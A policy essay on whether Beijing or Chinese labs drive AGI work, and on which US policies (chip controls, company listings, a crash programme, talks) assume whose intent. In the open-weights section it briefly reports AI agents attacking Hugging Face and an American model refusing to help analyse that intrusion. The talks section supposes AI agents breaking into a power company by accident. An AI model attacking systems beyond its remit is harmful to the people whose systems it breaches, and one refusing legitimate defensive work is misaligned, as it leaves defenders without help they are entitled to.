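| The state orders labs to close their weights | Small to moderate | Fear of cyberattacks |
| A lab closes its weights by its own choice | Very small | It wants more revenue |
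| More travel limits, or another meeting between Xi and a founder | Very small | Both already happen without an AGI programme |

Pooled compute comes first because it would set back other government goals, which adding a phrase to a plan would not. Chips that train one lab's model can't also serve hospitals, for example. Outsiders might notice other labs missing release dates or cloud customers losing capacity, but they could still miss the pooling because satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks a secret model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories that Mao's government built in remote regions. She expects people to be the harder part of keeping it secret, partly because many top researchers have worked abroad.

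A megaproject's budget is much more informative than its name. China already has a National Science and Technology Major Project for new-generation AI. On 27 November 2026 its office invited companies, universities and research institutes to apply for 2027. Each project can generally include up to ten organisations and five sub-projects, which suits a collection of separate research teams better than one very large training run. Tianjin University leads a current project to build an AI agent for materials science. Its budget is 100 million yuan, of which the central government pays 20 million, Tianjin Daily reported. DeepSeek's October funding round was more than 5,000 times the size of that central government grant.

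Other projects may be much bigger. The office described November's list as its "public" projects, so it may have others that it does not advertise. A few projects worth tens of billions of yuan each, with one lab in charge, would be a real change.

Forced mergers of AI labs would suggest that Beijing had made AGI a priority, because they would end the competition that has served China well so far. However, Beijing has also merged state-owned companies for commercial reasons. In 2015, it combined its two big train makers to stop them undercutting each other abroad. A merger of two struggling start-ups would therefore be weak evidence. If officials combined DeepSeek with Moonshot while both could still raise money easily, the evidence would be stronger, because the merger would be hard to explain on commercial grounds.

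Closed weights are weak evidence that the state has made a lab's pursuit of AGI a priority. Chinese companies have already begun to keep some models closed to earn more from them, and since Mythos, regulators have had a good security reason to demand it. An order to close weights would be stronger evidence if the government also kept the lab supplied with chips and money to build a more capable model. Without that support, the lab would only lose users and goodwill.

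The estimate should fall if a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a model as capable as Mythos and the Commerce Ministry issues the licence as a formality. It should also fall if officials send Huawei's best chips to factories and hospitals while DeepSeek waits for its order.

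## Whose intent should matter for US planning

Beijing probably has no large AGI programme, but at least two Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Planners in Washington have to decide which of these facts should count for more. American officials often talk as though China were a single competitor in a race to AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* cites Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who warns of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI, which says China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

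### Building AGI, using it and controlling who has it

Someone could intend to build AGI, to use it for the state's ends, or to control who has it, and could hold any one of these intents without the others. Liang Wenfeng, for example, wants to build AGI but releases his models' weights publicly, which gives up most control over who has them. A general might want to use AGI to plan a blockade but have no opinion about how to build it.

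In China, the labs mainly intend to build AGI, while the state mainly wants to use advanced AI and control access to it. AI+ is a programme for using AI, and officials would presumably extend it to more capable AI. The travel limits on researchers, the reversal of Manus's sale and the draft export list all concern who gets the technology. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The division isn't perfect, since the state also funds the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which wants to build AGI.

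This distinction makes part of the Jamestown Foundation article more convincing. The article predicts that success with AGI would tie the models to the Party's system of government and shape how China aligns, deploys and exports them. A government could want all of that from a model it did nothing to build. The article could therefore be right about what Beijing would do with AGI even if Beijing is not directing the work, as the article claims it is.

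Whose intent matters most also changes over time. Until somebody builds AGI, nobody can use or restrict it, so the labs' ambitions and resources matter most. After a breakthrough, the state's intent would matter much more, because officials could override a lab founder's wishes.

### What officials could demand after a breakthrough

Chinese officials could use several general laws to demand a lab's help, though China has no law specific to AGI. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security, and it defines data broadly enough to cover a model's weights. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property, presumably including data centres, after it declares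 a mobilisation. The intelligence law also requires agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but a lab that refused a request would have to rely on courts that answer to the Party.

Officials would probably begin less formally. They could ask the lab to delay its release, give ministries first use of the model and keep its staff in the country. A founder who needed Chinese chips and permission to list on the stock market would find it hard to refuse. Labs can refuse some requests while things are going well. Graylin and colleagues report that both central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a company that the Chinese state partly owns.

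The government would first have to know about the breakthrough. The Cyberspace Administration checks content before a public release, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory is perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin, found little public evidence that it can legally demand to see a private lab's model before release. Officials might therefore hear about AGI from the lab, or at the same time as everyone else.

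Officials could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, but they can't force researchers to come up with good ideas. If a takeover drove away half of Liang's team, Beijing could have a remarkable model but lack the people to build the next one.

Open weights change whose intent matters. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Officials could still have stopped the publication during those eleven days. Afterwards, both the Chinese and American armies could use K3 without asking Moonshot. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, because an American model had refused to help.

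If a lab published the weights of an AGI, the Chinese state could no longer control who had it. The state could still use the model, and demand the training methods and any unreleased successor. But the United States might gain more than China from the release, because running many copies of a large model takes a lot of chips and American companies have far more of them. A Chinese leader who understood this would want to stop the lab from publishing the weights.

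### The case for watching the state

Several writers disagree about what Beijing wants but agree that its intent is what matters. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, in The Wire China, use Chinese leaders' targets to judge whether China is racing, and the Jamestown article treats the race as a contest between political systems. In April testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan (2026) began with policymakers' goals, which he said do not include AGI.

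There are good reasons for their shared assumption. Only a state can take chips from other users, draft people or start a war. The outcomes that worry American planners most, such as an attack on the power grid or an invasion of Taiwan, would need a decision by China's leaders, however good a start-up's model was.

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT thinks that the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and perhaps Amazon probably exceeds what the Communist Party could currently put into AI. If he is right, those companies might outspend even a Chinese state programme. But he is comparing American companies with the Chinese state, so his comparison doesn't show that Chinese labs could do without the state's help.

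A better objection is that the state's intent can change much faster than the United States can respond. China's leaders could decide that AGI is vital a week after DeepSeek demonstrated it, when the hardest technical work would already be done. American planners who had relied on Beijing's lack of interest would then need years to catch up on chip controls, cyber defences and power supply.

### The case for watching the firms

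Firms choose which models to train, so their goals are arguably a better guide for US planning than the state's. The Wire China's 2026 reply to the sceptics comes close to this position.

Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, gives this view some unintended support. He reports that an AI expert from a leading Chinese university said at a meeting in Tokyo that AGI was not driving Party policy, and that private entrepreneurs and local governments were developing Chinese AI from the bottom up. Kulacki uses this to argue that there is no race to AGI. But if the Party doesn't direct the work, its plans can't show what the labs will build, and one has to look at the labs themselves.

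The main weakness of this position is that a firm's intent is a poor guide to what happens once it succeeds. Liang may sincerely want to satisfy his curiosity and keep prices low, but these wishes would not bind the Ministry of State Security. Sincere ambition also does not guarantee success. Yang Zhilin remained committed to AGI after Washington restricted the foreign chips that Moonshot rents, but his chances of achieving it probably fell.

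### The case for planning by capability

Some analysts prefer not to guess at anyone's intent. *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler's September report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), proposes measuring the absolute risks of Chinese AI, whatever the size of the American lead. Another CNAS (2026) report looks at the choices policymakers would face in different phases, from neither country having AGI to both having it. Just Security proposes that the United States test all sufficiently capable models, Chinese and American, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and keep those that fail out of the American market.

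Some dangers clearly don't depend on what the developer or its government intended. If a criminal uses an open-weight model to attack a hospital, the harm is the same whether the developer was pursuing AGI or the government was pursuing productivity. Tests would also catch a dangerous model from a country that nobody had thought to worry about, though keeping a model off the American market would do little to stop criminals from running it elsewhere.

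The approach works less well for decisions that take years. A country that wants more power stations or its own chip supply in 2030 has to start long before it can test that year's models, so it must forecast what Chinese labs will be able to do by then. That depends partly on who is trying to do what. Public tests also miss unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* that China has such models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than it looks.

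The same article also argues that a lead of a few months means little militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI. How hard an army tries to absorb it depends on what the state wants. Even Remler's case relies partly on intent, since one of his two main concerns is that the Communist Party will use Chinese models as instruments. It is hard to plan for war without asking what Beijing wants, but that question matters much less in planning against criminals.

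### An illustrative calculation

Some of this disagreement is about probabilities, and an example shows which ones matter. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the Chinese state makes AGI a priority before a given date. If it does, a Chinese lab has a 0.6 chance of reaching AGI by that date. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.3 in one version of the example and 0.05 in the other.

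| | Labs fairly strong alone | Labs weak alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching AGI without state backing | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| State prioritises AGI and a lab reaches it | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| State never prioritises AGI and a lab reaches it | 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Total chance of Chinese AGI | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Share of the total without state priority | Two thirds | One quarter |

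If the labs are fairly strong on their own, a planner who prepared only for a state AGI programme would miss two thirds of the cases in which China gets AGI, compared with only a quarter if the labs are weak on their own.

If *u* is the unaided chance, the two routes are equally likely when 0.8 × *u* = 0.12, so the break-even point is *u* = 0.15. Above that, most of the probability comes from labs that the state never made a priority. The break-even point depends heavily on the chance of state priority. It would fall to about 0.07 if that chance were 0.1, and rise to about 0.26 if it were 0.3.

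These shares exaggerate how much difference the state makes, because some of the labs it backed would have succeeded anyway. With strong labs, backing accounts for only 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06 of the total of 0.36. With weak labs, it accounts for 0.11 of a total of 0.16. Good intelligence about Beijing's AGI plans is therefore most valuable if the labs can't reach AGI by themselves.

The 0.2 should change with evidence such as budgets and the pooling of chips. The 0.6 depends on whether the state can supply what the labs lack. Electricity is probably not the problem, since China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan. He considers the manufacture of advanced chips the main near-term bottleneck, and the state is already trying very hard to fix that. An AGI priority could give one lab a bigger share of the chips but could not quickly produce many more, so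 0.6 may be too high.

The unaided chance depends on the labs' money, their access to chips and how much computing AGI requires. DeepSeek's funding in 2026 should raise it. The November rule on renting chips abroad should lower it, because Graylin found in July that frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in other countries. If Liang is right that the search for continual learning needs few chips, the rule matters less. Well-informed people could put the chance on opposite sides of 0.15, and so disagree about whose intent matters even if they agree about everything in Beijing's documents.

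The example also leaves out how bad each outcome would be. If AGI from a state programme were twice as dangerous to the United States as AGI from a private lab, the two routes would carry equal weight in the first version, at 0.24 each. But the difference in danger may be smaller, because officials could take over the private lab's model after the lab succeeded.

### What each American policy assumes

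The main American policies rest on different assumptions about Chinese intent, and some hardly depend on an AGI goal at all.

| Policy | Whose intent matters | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | The state's intent to use AI | Officials could use whatever a private lab builds |
| Company listings | The firm's | Washington can tell which firms help the military or security services |
| A crash AGI programme | The state's intent to build AGI | Beijing is racing to AGI, or soon will be |
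| Adoption policy | The state's intent to use AI | Beijing's main bet is on spreading AI |
| Talks with Beijing | The state's intent to control AI | Beijing wants limits and can make its labs keep them |

Chip controls apply to a company because it is Chinese, so an AGI lab and a food-delivery firm face the same November rule. This makes sense if anything a Chinese company builds could end up with the state. The law gives the labs little power to keep their work from the army, and the controls would make much less sense if they could.

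Sales of Nvidia's H200 offer some indirect evidence that Beijing is not in a hurry to reach AGI. The H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that these companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government in a hurry would probably want every good chip it could get. But the evidence is weak because until November labs could rent better chips abroad.

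**Company listings**, which place particular firms under sanctions or export restrictions, are the policy for which a firm's own conduct matters most. Removal from these lists was the request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified, while Huawei has accepted that its own is permanent. Graylin suggests removing a few non-sensitive firms on conditions, since Washington could check their behaviour and relist them. The objection is that a firm might keep every promise and still have to help the Chinese security services later.

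The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a crash AGI programme its leading recommendation in November 2024. It wanted Congress to fund an effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. China has no such programme, which weakens the case for a US one, though someone could still favour it as a way to get ahead of private Chinese labs.

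Spending by American companies has made the Manhattan Project comparison a little dated. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, about twenty times the roughly $30 billion that the whole Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Chan thinks China does have a programme like the Manhattan Project, but for making chips. That shows Beijing can mount a concentrated effort when it wants to, and that it chose a different goal.

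**Adoption policy** was closest to Chan's own advice. He told the committee to keep the controls on cutting-edge chips, chipmaking tools and sales to the Chinese military, but to put most of its effort elsewhere:

- Energy: speed up permits and grid connections for data centres, and fix shortages of equipment such as transformers.
- Open models: consider paying or otherwise encouraging American labs to release good open-weight models, because developers around the world are building on Chinese ones.
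- Research: give university researchers far more computing power for long-term work that companies may neglect.
- Safety: develop common protocols with China, and possibly a channel for sharing information about suspicious use of models.

Only part of this advice depends on Chan's view that Chinese policymakers do not seek AGI. More electricity and better-equipped universities would also help the United States in a race to AGI. But his request that Congress shift its attention away from export controls does depend on that view. If Beijing did make AGI a priority, slowing China by even a year or two could be very valuable, and Chan himself says the controls have slowed it in the near term.

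His emphasis on adoption also corrects the American habit, described in American Affairs, of judging the competition by model benchmarks, data centres and AGI timelines instead of by what the Chinese are trying to do. But the correction can go too far, because if AGI arrived soon and could do most human work, skill at installing today's models might not matter much.

### What the talks with Beijing can and can't do

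Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls. At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments agreed to set up the dialogue and an incident channel.

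The White House named its AI dialogue with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name could easily mislead, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general. The Chinese version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an AI dialogue. Beijing's participation is therefore no evidence that it aims for AGI, or even that it expects superintelligence in the usual sense.

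Trump and Xi described their aims differently. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of managing AI and keeping it under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Xi's words fit an intent to control AI and a wish to look responsible equally well.

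In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Xinhua's report of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but not this military agreement, which is hard to rely on when only one side describes it.

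The incident channel is more concrete, though Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had defined which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other. It could be useful even if the two sides distrust each other. Tsinghua University's security institute, CISS, warns that governments may mistake an AI failure for a hostile act. If a Chinese lab's AI agents broke into an American power company by accident, Washington would want Beijing to say so quickly.

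Here the state's intent matters more than the firm's. DeepSeek can't promise how the Chinese army will behave, and Beijing can tell DeepSeek to report an accident. But officials will have little to share through a channel between governments if they don't know what is happening inside the labs.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) gives a less generous reading of Beijing's motives, in which China is trying to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. That is probably partly true. An incident channel could still be worth having, but this reading suggests that Washington should judge the talks by whether China sends useful warnings, and shouldn't offer chips in exchange for the channel. Graylin thinks proposals about criminals using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have a better chance than proposals about losing control of AI, because Chinese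 regulators focus more on information security than on catastrophic risks.

### Whether American policy could create a Chinese AGI programme

In the Brookings discussion, Edelman raised the possibility that American restrictions had produced a "self-fulfilling prophecy" on chips. Xi would have wanted domestic chips anyway, but American actions may have strengthened the nationalists in Beijing enough to win support for the expensive effort to make them. Edelman admitted that nobody may ever know.

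The timing gives his suggestion some support. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, notes that within weeks of the American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told scientists that China could not buy or beg for core technologies. Chan thinks that controls on Huawei and then on AI chips greatly accelerated China's semiconductor effort. Chinese-made chips had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. But Chan also notes that China had set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls seem to have sped up China's pursuit of a goal it already had.

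Even if American curbs push China to make its own chips, they may not push it to pursue AGI. Chinese commentators argue that more curbs will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency (Asia Times, 2026), though they have an interest in discouraging the curbs. After eight years of growing restrictions, Beijing has a huge chip programme but no known AGI programme of similar size. This is decent evidence that chip controls don't easily provoke one. That pattern may not hold for stronger measures, or for a Chinese leadership that has seen what Claude Mythos can do.

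Anthropic argues that waiting is riskier. It says that if the United States and its allies stop chip smuggling and distillation now, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, but that the opportunity may not last. American labs could use that lead to make their own systems safer, if they chose to. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such measures because it sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. Its argument could still be right. It doesn't depend on Beijing wanting AGI, only on Chinese labs being close behind and the state being able to use what they build.

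If tighter controls cut the labs' unaided chance of AGI from the illustrative 0.3 to 0.2, and left the chance with state backing at 0.6, the total chance would fall from 0.36 to 0.28. In this example, the controls would do more harm than good only if they also more than doubled the chance of state priority from 0.2, because at 0.4 the total returns to 0.36 (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2).

The margin is much thinner if a state programme would be more dangerous. If AGI from such a programme counts as twice as bad, the controls stop being worthwhile once the chance of state priority reaches 0.28. The controls could also make a state-backed programme more likely to succeed in the long run, if they left China with a better chip industry. The argument is therefore closer than either side usually suggests, and it depends on how much worse AGI would be if the Chinese state had directed its development from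 the start.

An American crash programme, announced as a race against China, would do worse by this measure. It would not take any chips away from DeepSeek or Moonshot, so their chance of reaching AGI unaided would stay about the same. It would also show China's leaders that Washington considers AGI worth a national mobilisation, which might persuade some who now doubt that it is. The case for such a programme would have to rest on the benefits to the United States of reaching AGI first.
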